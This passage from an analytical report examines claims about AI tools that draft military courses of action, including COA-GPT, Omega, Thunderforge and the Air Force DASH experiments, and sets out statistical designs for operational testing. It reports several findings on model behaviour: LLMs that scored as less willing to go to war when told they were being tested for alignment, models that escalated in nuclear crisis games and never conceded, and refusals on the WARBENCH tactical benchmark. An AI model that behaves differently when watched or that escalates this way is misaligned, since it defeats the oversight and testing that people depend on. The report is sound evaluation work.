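The claim that software can produce a course of action in seconds has better support, if "produce" means "draft". In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) describe a system they built at the Army Research Laboratory around GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They gave it a mission, a description of the terrain, the position of every unit and excerpts from doctrine. It returned a named plan with a command for each friendly unit. A user could then ask for changes in ordinary language.

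The researchers tested the plans in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. The game's built-in AI controlled the enemy, which defended fixed positions at the crossings while one aviation unit flew a set patrol. A plan earned ten points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten for each friendly unit destroyed or driven back across a bridge.

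The researchers generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and ran each plan ten times. The game is mostly deterministic, so repeating a plan adds little information. The effective sample size for each version is therefore closer to five than to 50, and all the plans were for the same battle.

The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4% below a human expert on average, a good result for a general-purpose model not trained on this battle. However, it received two rounds of scripted human advice, such as telling both friendly aviation units to attack the enemy's aircraft. COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the human or the other AI methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this may be because its units followed their opening orders to the end, while the human expert could redirect units throughout with a mouse and keyboard. The experiment therefore compared a fixed plan with live control,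 which probably put COA-GPT at a disadvantage, and did not test a machine's plan against a staff's plan.

Goecks and Waytowich compared COA-GPT, which produces plans in a few seconds, with an older AI method that needed 112,000 simulated battles to learn the scenario. The result shows that an LLM can take on a new scenario without retraining, which is useful. But the comparison includes the older system's training time and not the time OpenAI spent training GPT-4 Turbo. It also can't show how much time an Army staff would save, because no planning staff took part. The closest figure is the researchers' estimate that a final plan takes "just a few minutes" once a commander has asked for changes. That estimate is for a battle that leaves out fuel, ammunition supply and higher headquarters.

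In July 2026, the Army took COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large field experiment at Fort Irwin in California, where soldiers could direct it by drawing on a shared map. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes a platform that could cut planning "from days or hours to seconds". The laboratory published this on July 24, five days before the experiment ended, and gave no measured results. The days or hours are the time a staff needs for the whole planning process, while the seconds appear to be the time the software needs to produce a draft. The laboratory calls COA-GPT an experimental testbed and says it still has to study how such tools change the work of planning staffs.

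Omega, from the start-up Smack Technologies, plans strikes for the coming months, the next few days and the present moment. All the public figures for its speed are vendor claims, and they have changed. In March 2026, Smack Technologies promised planning "in seconds across all time horizons". By August, the company was saying in CNA's *Pentagon pressure to move AI faster drives Smack's new funding round* that Omega generates options in minutes and repairs disrupted plans in seconds. The two claims could describe different tasks or versions, but a buyer should ask which figure applies to a new plan for a whole campaign.

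Smack at least offers a baseline. Its chief executive, Andy Markoff, told Military Times that people sometimes take about a month to build the long-range plan and one to four days to plan the next one to four days. For immediate decisions, he said, "you only have a few seconds, and it only takes a few seconds." It isn't clear whether that last figure describes people or Omega, and if it describes people, a tool could save little time on those decisions.

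Markoff's baselines are recollections from an experienced former Marine and may be about right, but the month covers all of a staff's work on the plan, including work that Omega leaves to people. In the company's 14-minute demonstration video, a commander uploads intelligence and planning documents, then selects units and boundaries before the software generates a plan. Markoff says people can adjust the result afterwards. A fair test would measure the time from the upload to the commander's approval, and have experienced planners score the plan without knowing whether Omega or a staff wrote it. Smack has prototype contracts with the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab and the Joint Fires Network, and either customer could ask for such a test before buying in quantity.

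### Whole plans: the 36% claim and "faster and sooner"

Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* is a sponsored page on Defense One's website that advertises an eBook to military planners. It offers to cut "strategic and operational planning time by 36%" and promises real-world results from the Thunderforge prototype at Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. The 36% is a vendor claim, and the page gives no baseline, number of trials or quality score. It also doesn't state outright that the figure was measured at those commands. Readers must fill in a registration form to get the eBook.

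The claim is still more useful than "seconds", because it appears to cover planning as a whole and is modest enough to be true. By the formula, a saving of 36% requires changes to steps that together took at least 36% of the time. If there were 13 equal steps, software would have to eliminate at least five, since eliminating four would save only 31%. Scale AI says its agents shorten the analysis of data and the generation of options. If those two jobs took 40% of a staff's time, the agents would have to do them ten times faster, assuming that checking the results added no time. If the jobs took only 30%, speeding them up could not save 36%.

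The size of any time saving also depends on what "planning" covers. DefenseScoop (2025) lists the tasks the military wanted Thunderforge to do, including summarising information, drafting operations plans and orders, and war-gaming and comparing COAs. The Washington Times (2026) quotes two advocates of AI agents as saying that full operational plans take two years to write. A 36% saving would be almost nine months on a two-year plan, but 26 hours on a 72-hour cycle. These would be very different achievements, and the 26-hour saving would be much easier to measure.

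The claim in the page's title is for more COAs as well as less time, but extra COAs can take longer to assess. Henley (2025) reports that in one DASH experiment machines generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. If officers spend an hour war-gaming each option, three options take three hours and 90 take 90 hours. Thunderforge's automated war-gaming might avoid this, but the time saved would then depend on how far the staff can trust the automated war game.

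Indo-Pacific Command had a good opportunity to test whether planning had become faster. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* describes the command's plan to use Thunderforge in the second half of Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. The command had already run one exercise with the tools. If it logged when each draft began, when the commander approved it and how much the staff had to correct, those logs would be the best available check on the 36% figure. The buyer should request them from the command as well as from Scale AI.

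Commanders who use these tools have made broader claims. In DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026), General Randall Reed of Transportation Command says AI is making his command "much, much faster" and gives it better information. Admiral Richard Correll of Strategic Command says it lets his people decide faster. Neither gives a figure, a baseline or a quality score.

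Their statements are some evidence, because both men are responsible for the results and neither is selling software. Optimisation software is also good at routing aircraft and ships. But Reed describes something narrower than the "war plans" in the headline. He says AI helps his staff generate transport options sooner for Correll to consider, so that Correll can develop his own options faster. That speeds up one input to another command's plan. Reed also says AI predicts weather and sea states that can speed up or slow down a movement. This may get cargo to its destination sooner without shortening the planning.

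Transportation Command may be the easiest place to measure whether planning has become faster, since it moves troops and equipment constantly and can compare similar requests. It would need to record the time from request to approved route, with and without the tool, and how many of those routes planners later had to change.

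## Checking whether the plans would work: the Air Force experiments

A plan produced in seconds is useful only if forces could carry it out. Evaluators usually measure this as viability, the share of proposed plans they judge to be executable within limits such as fuel, range and available aircraft. In the invented strike on three sites, the two-wave option was not viable because it needed more refuellings than the tanker could provide.

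Most publicly available figures on plan viability come from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), the Air Force's series of two-week experiments. In the third round, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the plans people made. This is good evidence that software can handle one part of planning, but much weaker evidence about any tool now in service, because the Air Force tested unnamed prototypes on unclassified data and compared them with people working outside their usual jobs.

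### One decision at a time

DASH follows the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, which Colonel Jonathan Zall developed for the Air Force. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025), the model divides command and control into 52 decisions and lists the information a person needs for each. Thirteen of them belong to battle management, the direction of aircraft and other forces during an operation. Each step feeds the next, and DASH has worked on three:

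- Perceive actionable entity: decide what to do about an object, such as strike it, rescue it or resupply it
- Match effectors: choose the best available weapon system for the job
- Generate battle courses of action: add the sensors, jamming, refuelling and other support that the weapon needs, and work out the timing

A "course of action" in DASH is therefore a plan that a crew builds in minutes for one tactical problem. The results may not carry over to software for planning whole operations, such as Thunderforge.

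DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes how each round of the wargames works. Air battle managers first go through a scenario with the tools they use at their home bases, while software teams watch. The teams then write AI tools and test them in further simulations, and the battle managers give feedback. At the end, the Air Force compares performance with and without the AI tools. Because the run without AI comes first, some of any improvement may come from practice.

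Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, of the squadron that hosts DASH, distinguishes it from a test. "In a test, people go in expecting to pass," he told DefenseScoop. His team wants to discover new things and leaves it to others to make sure the software is ready for operations.

| Round | Task | Participants | Published speed | Published quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Decide what to do about an object | US and Canadian battle managers, five software teams | Decisions seven times as fast | Machine errors "on par" with human ones |
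| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | US battle managers, seven software teams | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, against 3 in about 16 minutes | Errors similar to human ones, but some plans not viable |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Build courses of action | US, Canadian and British operators, seven software teams | Under 1 minute, against about 19 | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |
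| MASH, May 2026 | All three steps in sequence | US Air Force and Space Force operators, seven software teams | One officer's estimate of five or six tasks in the time of one | No figure |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and build courses of action | A Space Force-led crew with Air Force battle managers, industry developers | No figure | No figure |

### DASH-1: faster, with errors "on par"

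*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that average decision time in the first round fell to a seventh when crews used the AI tools. The tools responded to more than twice as many problems as people did without AI and produced three times as many valid solutions. Henley is an Air Force public affairs writer, so these are the service's own figures. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* adds that the figures came from an initial analysis and that the scenarios with and without AI were similar but not identical.

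If both counts use people working alone as the baseline, the tools produced less than 1.5 times as many valid solutions per problem. Much of the gain came from working on more problems, which helps when a crew has more tasks than it can handle.

Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the team behind DASH, said the machines' errors were "on par with human error", but he gave no human error rate. In the later DASH-3 experiment, 52% of the plans people made fell short. If people had done as badly earlier, matching them would be a low standard. His statement also covers only the machines' own answers, whereas the sevenfold speed-up came from people and tools working together. The relevant error rate for an operation is that of those combined teams, which does not seem to be public.

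### DASH-2: 400 times as fast, with some plans that would fail

For the second round, six companies and a team of Air Force engineers built tools to match weapons to targets in a simulated air battle. A DefenseScoop reporter watched part of the event for *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). In 45-minute simulations, the software read each incoming order and gave the battle manager a ranked list of options, often with reasons. The options included Army missile defences, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities. Several battle managers said this made the problems harder but showed them choices they would not have considered.

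The best-known result comes from Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the DASH team. He told reporters that the AI had produced ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold difference from these figures:

- AI: 10 plans ÷ 8 seconds = 1.25 plans a second
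- Staff: 3 plans ÷ 960 seconds = 0.003125 plans a second, or one every 5.3 minutes
- Ratio: 1.25 ÷ 0.003125 = 400

This ratio combines two gains, since the AI finished 120 times sooner and produced 3.3 times as many plans. A crew that needs only one good plan benefits mainly from the earlier finish. Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over from Cannon, gave DefenseScoop quite different figures, with recommendations coming sixteen times as fast and thirty times as many solutions. He may have been timing a larger part of the decision or averaging over more tools. Anyone who quotes a speed-up from DASH-2 should say which figure they mean.

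Bad plans make little difference to a ratio this large. If three of the AI's ten plans would fail and all three of the staff's would work, the AI would still have produced viable plans 280 times as fast. But people would have to find the bad plans, and at two minutes a plan, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff needed to write its three.

The official accounts of the software's accuracy can both be right. Henley reports that it was on par with human performance, and Claude said the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", but people also propose plans that would fail. If the tool produces far more plans than people do at the same error rate, it also produces far more bad ones.

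Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. About 70% of one vendor's recommendations were valid, though that vendor may not be either of these two. At that rate, about 90 of the 300 options for each problem would be invalid, while a crew with the same error rate that proposed three plans would have about one invalid plan to find. Ohlund said a single fix to the algorithm would have raised the 70% to more than 90%, but that figure is a projection.

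Ranking the options should reduce the problem, because an officer may look only at the first few. The Air Force does not appear to have published how often those few are viable, which would be the most useful figure.

In one example Claude gave, the AI proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. Both The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* report it. An infrared sensor finds its target by heat, which cloud can block. Such a weapon may be in range, on an available aircraft and powerful enough for the target, so the plan looks sound to anyone who doesn't think about the weather. Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors like this are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct.

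The Air Force was partly responsible for these errors. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the host squadron, told DefenseScoop that some experiments produced inaccurate decisions because the Air Force had not provided weather data. People would have considered the weather automatically. Developers can easily write a rule against using infrared weapons in cloud once someone has noticed the gap, but they also have to find the other missing factors. Claude said two weeks of coding did not leave enough time for all the checks.

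Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's battle-management programmes, argued for starting with narrow uses of AI, where operators still have a fairly good sense of what the answer should look like. That is sensible but may not be enough, because matching a weapon to a target is already one of the narrower planning tasks, and the tools still made mistakes that a reviewer could easily miss.

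### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

In the third round, people and AI tools built complete courses of action. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* describes problems ranging from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy vessel. People and tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including the commander's intent and spreadsheets showing how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. Participants had an hour to solve the problems.

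Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the AI tools generated courses of action in under a minute, accounting for risk, fuel, timing, forces and routes. The best tool reached 97% "viability and tactical validity". People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met the same standard. Neither account explains the scoring rules or says whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software. The score is pass or fail, so a barely workable plan counts as much as an excellent one.

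Ohlund gave Breaking Defense many of the reasons for caution, but he didn't stress that the 97% is the best tool's score, while the 48% describes typical human performance. The Air Force has not published scores for the other tools or for the best human crew. Picking the best tool after the test also favors tools that got lucky. If all seven teams' tools had the same 85% chance of producing a viable plan, and each produced 33 plans, the highest of the seven scores would average about 93%. The Air Force would have to test the winning tool again on new problems to find out how much of its lead was real.

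The organisers also deliberately set problems outside the participants' normal training. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved space, cyber, electronic warfare and ships. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers added time pressure, which affects people but not software. The 48% therefore doesn't show how often an experienced staff gets its regular work wrong.

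The Air Force had a good reason for this choice, because a major war would also confront crews with unfamiliar problems. People forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing under pressure, while the best tools retained all of it. This advantage would probably be smaller in work a crew does every day.

Unclassified data made the comparison harder to interpret. Battle managers normally work on classified networks with real performance figures for their weapons. Because security approval for those networks is slow, the experiment used unclassified approximations. As a result, the people could not use some of what they knew, and the tools did not have to process the flawed records found on a real network.

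The simulation still mostly excluded weather, the source of the known error in DASH-2. Henley reports that people added weather effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A tool could have reached 97% without ever having to rule out an infrared weapon because of cloud.

The winning tool also had a lot of human help. Its developers had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The 97% therefore reflects both the software and this preparation, and the "under one minute" seems to exclude the preparation time. In a war, someone would have to repeat this work whenever the guidance or the weapons data changed.

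Building courses of action is only one of the 13 steps in battle management, so DASH-3 did not show that a tool could take a problem from first detection to an order that forces could execute. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The Air Force did not name the companies, so a vendor that quotes the 97% figure would need to show that its own tool achieved it and that it now sells the same version.

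Ohlund also said his team observed no hallucinations in DASH-3. He presumably meant invented facts, because Henley's broader definition, incorrect or irrelevant outputs, would include the 3% of the best tool's plans that fell short. The infrared error in DASH-2 was an omission, although The War Zone's headline called such errors hallucinations. A tool could therefore repeat that error without inventing any facts.

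First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, said some of the AI outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. She seems to mean that the plans needed finishing, not that 80% of them worked, so her figure isn't comparable with the 97%. If a plan that scored as viable still needed work, the time to finish it should be added to the AI's time before comparing it with the human crews' 19 minutes.

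### How many plans are behind the 97%?

The Air Force does not appear to have published how many plans it scored in DASH-3. Suppose, for illustration, that 97% meant 32 viable plans out of 33. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with that result, would be about 84% to 99.9% under the standard exact method (Clopper-Pearson). A tool with a true rate of only 84% would still score at least 32 out of 33 in about one of every 40 such tests.

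Commanders would treat a tool that fails once in six plans very differently from one that fails once in a thousand, but this result would be compatible with both. More plans would narrow the range:

| Hypothetical result | Share viable | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI: 32 of 33 plans | 97% | 84% to 99.9% |
| AI: 97 of 100 plans | 97% | 91% to 99.4% |
| AI: 291 of 300 plans | 97% | 94% to 98.6% |
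| People: 16 of 33 plans | 48% | 31% to 67% |

Even with only 33 plans on each side, the intervals for the tool and the people don't overlap. If every plan were an independent trial, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap that large. The small sample would therefore make the exact figure of 97% less certain than the finding that the best tool did better under those conditions.

Plans for the same problem are probably not independent. If a tool misses a threat on one route, every plan that uses the route may fail. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

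effective sample = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of plans, *m* is the number of plans per problem, and *ρ* measures how strongly plans for one problem succeed or fail together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). If the 33 plans came from 11 problems, with three plans each, and *ρ* were 0.5, they would carry about as much information as 16 or 17 independent plans. If *ρ* were 1, there would be only 11 independent results, and the lower limit would be about 72% even if all 11 were successes.

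By the same calculation, DASH-2's large output is weaker evidence than it looks. With *ρ* at 0.5, 6,000 solutions to 20 problems provide only about as much evidence as 40 independent ones. The Air Force would learn far more about reliability from a few plans on each of 200 problems than from hundreds of plans on each of 20. No interval accounts for kinds of problem that the experiment left out, however many plans it included.

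### The 2026 rounds: three tools in a chain

In May 2026, an Air Force experiment called MASH (Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) linked all three steps for the first time. Henley reports in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* that the participants worked on problems across air, space, cyber, sea and land. In each simulation, one tool recommended what to do about a target, another ranked the weapons and a third built courses of action. Teams from different companies had made the three tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

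The only public performance figure comes from one user, Captain Adam Sochia. He said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and could complete five or six with the tool's help. The team had another week of practice by then, so the tool may not account for all of the improvement. Sochia also called the tool's options accurate, but there is no published score to check that against.

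The viability results were still unpublished in July, when Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data analysis was under way and that early trends showed much faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). Elizabeth Frost, who led the work for the laboratory, described a remarkable rise in the volume and quality of courses of action in the second week but gave no figures. No viability rate for MASH appears to have been published since.

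That rate matters more for a chain of steps than for a single tool. If each step were right 97% of the time, errors were independent and nobody corrected them, a three-step chain would be right about 91% of the time and the full 13-step chain 67%. People checking the work between steps could catch many of these errors, so the Air Force should publish the viability rate for the whole chain, with and without their corrections.

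The main change in the July 2026 round was the addition of a crew under a Space Force leader. According to a caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026), the teams built tools to automatically recommend actions against targets and quickly generate courses of action. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that the scenarios included geography, logistics and real-time changes to the rules of engagement, which govern when forces may use weapons. Software measured how each run went and immediately showed the results to vendors and operators, but Henley's article gives no figures for speed or viability.

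Ohlund says the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These are closer to the decisions commanders face but harder to score. Two experts can usually agree on whether a tanker has enough fuel but may disagree about whether a risk is worth taking. Future rounds will need several evaluators for each plan and a published measure of how often they agree.

### A Maven experiment with no error rate

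The DASH figures are for tools that developers wrote or adapted in about two weeks. The same squadron had run a four-day experiment in June 2025 with software from the Maven Smart System, which US forces use. *Air Force experiments with using AI to seek combat targets* (Fletcher, 2025) reports that the AI recommended targets in a simulated battle while observers compared its recommendations with the judgements of experienced personnel.

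The Air Force called human judgement "complementary" to the machine's output. It also refined the algorithms with the more accurate information that people had produced, so people must have been right in at least some cases where the software was not. Fletcher's account gives no count of those cases and mentions no hallucinations. DASH-2 seems to be the only Air Force planning experiment publicly reported to have produced hallucinations, but the service has published too little about errors for the lack of other reports to be very reassuring.

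If the observers' records from June 2025 name the model version, they would be more useful than the 97% figure for judging Maven, because they cover software that later came into wartime use.

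## Designing a test that resembles combat

An operational test has typical users try a system under realistic conditions to find out whether it works for its mission. The DASH experiments had a different purpose, and their tidy data and hour-long problems don't show how a tool would perform in a war. To find that out, a command needs a test with tired people, bad data and an enemy who interferes. It also needs to settle the test's design, including the scenarios and the pass mark, before anyone switches the tool on, because a tester who chooses them after seeing the results can make almost any tool look ready.

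### What the tool is for and what counts as failure

The claim that a tool "helps with planning" is too vague to test. For the invented strike on three sites, a testable requirement would be that, within two hours of receiving the target list, the tool and its users must give the air commander at least two plans that the squadrons could fly the next day. This requirement specifies the user, the product and the time limit. A tool that meets it may still be useless for planning a month-long campaign, so testers should state which job they covered.

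They also have to define a failed plan. A single count of errors won't do, because a wrong callsign and a bomb on a hospital would each count as one. Evaluators can grade failures by their consequences instead:

| Severity | Example in the three-site strike | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Two aircraft have the same callsign | An officer fixes it in minutes |
| Serious | The plan needs six refuellings and the tanker can manage four | One wave stays on the ground |
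| Critical | The weapons store has moved to the no-strike list, but the plan still attacks it | Civilians may die |

A test should also count the plans a tool refuses to write. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) gave nine LLMs 136 tactical problems based on conflicts since 1945, and GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of them. All three commercial models refused the problems linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while none of the nine refused any from the former Soviet region. A command in the Middle East would want to know about such refusals before a war. Versions that developers adapt for military customers may refuse less often, so the command has to test the version on its own network.

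Legal failures belong near the top of the scale. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law at 92% of the points where a legal limit applied. According to Li and colleagues, the stronger models' violations were mostly subtle, such as misjudging whether expected civilian harm was out of proportion to the military gain. A reviewer could easily miss such mistakes.

### Scenarios in which things go wrong

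The choice of scenarios can affect a test's results as much as the choice of model. Li and colleagues scored plans from 0 to 1 on their choice of targets, allocation of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops. Claude scored higher than DeepSeek-V3.2 on every kind of terrain, but DeepSeek's score in open desert (0.85) was higher than Claude's in cities (0.80). A vendor could therefore make a weaker tool look stronger by demonstrating it in a desert.

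Testers should draw most scenarios from the command's own work, in roughly the proportions in which they occur, and use them to estimate the failure rate. They should also run a separate set of rare, dangerous scenarios to find weaknesses, but leave those results out of the estimate because they would distort it. The vendor should not see either set in advance.

Tidy demonstrations tend to leave out the following conditions, all of which a tester can stage in the three-site strike:

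| Condition | How to stage it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or late data | Give the tool a tanker report that is six hours old | Whether the plan flags the report's age |
| Contradictory data | Have two sources put the radar in different places | Whether the tool shows both or silently picks one |
| Decoys and false signals | Add a dummy launcher and fake radar emissions | How many aircraft attack decoys |
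| Broken links | Cut the network halfway through | How long the staff takes to produce a usable plan anyway |
| An adapting opponent | Let officers playing the enemy study earlier plans and move their forces | Whether plans still work on the third day |
| Fatigue | Set the hardest problem at the end of a long shift | How many errors the staff misses, compared with a fresh team |

Li and colleagues measured how bad data affects LLMs. They deleted sentences from each problem or replaced facts with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. Claude, the best of the nine models, scored 0.84 with complete information, 0.82 with 20% missing, 0.74 with 40% missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. Contradictions lowered its score more, to 0.48 at the 40% level. Models tended to follow one report and ignore the other. When a lot of information was missing, they often fell back on crude measures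 such as troop numbers instead of asking for more information.

The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact figures. The three LLMs that did the scoring were also among the nine tested. The researchers checked these automated judges against human experts on only 27 scenarios, and only for legal judgements, not tactical quality. No human staff worked with the same gaps, so it is unclear whether people would have done better than 0.52. The deletions were also random, whereas an enemy would try to hide the most important facts.

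Staff can lose access to the model when a network link breaks, because the strongest LLMs run in data centres. One fallback is a small model on a laptop. Li and colleagues tried three, which scored between 0.17 and 0.22. Compressing them heavily to save memory cut the scores to between 0.10 and 0.15, and the compressed models still took 17 to 20 seconds per decision. Small models are improving, but testers should score any fallback separately from the main model. They should also make the staff finish some plans without AI. Staff who lose the habit of planning without machines may be unable to do so when the network fails, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

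The same article points out that an enemy can mislead a planning tool with decoy formations and false signals, without touching the software. The officers who play the enemy should be free to try this and to learn from what they see, unlike COA-GPT's opponent, which held fixed positions.

Deadlines should vary as well. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three LLMs play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, on a scale where 1,000 means all-out nuclear war.

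With only twelve games, a split in wins at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time if deadlines made no difference. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the storylines. Even so, a tester who had run only the open-ended games would have described GPT-5.2 as passive.

None of the three models ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an older experiment that found five LLMs prone to sudden escalation during a simulated 14-day crisis. A planning tool built on such a model might rarely suggest waiting or pulling back, so the test should include some problems where one of these is the best answer.

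Six conditions, each present or absent, make 64 combinations, too many for most staff exercises. But six well-chosen runs can cover every pair of conditions in all four ways, with both present, both absent, or either one alone. This is a simple form of combinatorial testing, one of the methods in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled systems. The runs can reveal two conditions that cause problems together, such as late data and a tired staff, but six are far too few to estimate a failure rate.

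### Asking the same question again

An LLM can answer the same question differently each time, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. Researchers from CSIS and Scale AI, the company that leads Thunderforge, tested how much this matters in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026). They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied the country and the wording, and gave each version to eight LLMs five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

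In the escalation scenarios, all five answers matched for only 43% of the prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

These are not error rates, because the multiple-choice questions had no correct answer. The researchers also had no human group to compare with the models. They shuffled the options each time, which may explain a little of the disagreement. Consistency does not make a model safe either. Gemini was the most consistent on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

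Some variation in a planning tool's output is harmless. If five runs give five different routes that all work, the enemy may even find the strikes harder to predict. Variation is dangerous when some of the plans work and others don't. A tool that fails one run in ten has a 90% chance of passing a single demonstration, but only a 59% chance of passing five in a row. Testers should therefore repeat each problem and report the worst plan as well as the average.

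Repeating a test does not help if the model behaves differently whenever it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 LLMs how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model answered 32 versions of the scenario ten times, with and without the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". Adding the sentence lowered the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score fell.

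The words "human values" may account for part of the drop, since the experiment could not separate their effect from that of mentioning a test. Choosing whether to start a war is also very different from assigning tankers. But a planning tool could respond to similar cues, because military exercise messages normally carry the word "exercise" so that nobody mistakes them for real orders. On an isolated network, testers can run some problems with and without that label and compare the plans.

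### A fair comparison, then the whole team

DASH-3 compared the tools with people working outside their usual jobs. A command should compare a new tool with its own experienced staff using their current software. On each problem, one team plans with the tool and another of similar experience plans without it. The teams swap halfway through the test so that the better team does not always have the tool. Evaluators then score the plans without knowing how each team made them.

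Suppose the teams tackle 60 problems. Both plans work on 45 of them and both fail on two. Only the plan made with the tool works on ten, and only the plan made without it works on three. Plans made with the tool therefore succeed on 55 problems, and plans made without it succeed on 48. The evidence for a difference comes from the 13 problems where the results differed. If the tool made no difference, a split at least as uneven as ten to three, in either direction, would happen about 9% of the time. A test of 60 problems could take weeks and still not establish whether the tool provides a modest benefit.

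The most important result is the failure rate of the tool and staff together. If 3% of the tool's plans are bad and the staff catches four out of five, 0.6% get through. If a tired night shift catches only half, 1.5% get through. The staff may also add mistakes of its own, so testers have to measure the combined rate instead of calculating it from the separate rates for the tool and the staff. In its manual, the Department of Defense asks testers to check whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour.

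### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a tool gets through *n* independent trials without a critical failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
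|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

Showing that critical failures happen less than 1% of the time takes about 300 independent trials with no critical failures. Running 20 scenarios 15 times each also gives 300 trials, but if results on the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, these are equivalent to only about 38 independent trials, and the upper bound on the critical failure rate is about 8%.

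One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% after 300 trials. Getting it back below 1% would take about 474 trials with only that one failure. The tester has to fix the number of trials and permitted failures in advance, because someone who keeps adding trials until the bound looks good will pass too many bad tools.

Requiring zero failures also rejects good tools. A tool with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, would complete 300 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. A test of 1,000 trials that allows up to four failures sets the same 1% standard, and this tool would pass it 44% of the time. The longer test is therefore fairer to the vendor without making it easier for a bad tool to pass.

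Such numbers are feasible for small tasks. If each trial takes 20 minutes, 300 trials take 100 hours. But 300 runs of a 72-hour air planning cycle would take 900 days, so no command is likely to show directly that a tool spoils fewer than 1% of its full air plans. Testers can instead run the software alone thousands of times on points that a computer can check, such as fuel and the no-strike list, and involve staff only in fewer, longer trials. For the worst failures, a separate program that blocks any attack on a listed site may offer more protection than any feasible number of trials, as long as the list is current.

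The pass mark can then depend on severity. For the three-site tool, a command might require a critical failure rate below 1% and a serious failure rate no more than a preset margin above that of its unaided staff. It might accept minor errors if the staff still finishes sooner after fixing them. It should also write down before the test what will happen if the tool fails, such as limiting it to transport planning, because nobody has a result to defend yet.

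### When a change voids the result

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the failure rate stays the same throughout the trials. That rate applies only to one combination of model, settings, instructions, data feeds and working procedures. If the supplier replaces the model after trial 300, the count restarts at zero, even though the new model may well be better, because the earlier trials didn't test it.

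A new data feed can do just as much damage. Suppose a squadron's system starts reporting fuel in pounds while the planning tool expects kilograms. Even though the model hasn't changed, every aircraft now appears to have more than twice the fuel it has, and the optimiser will send some of them too far.

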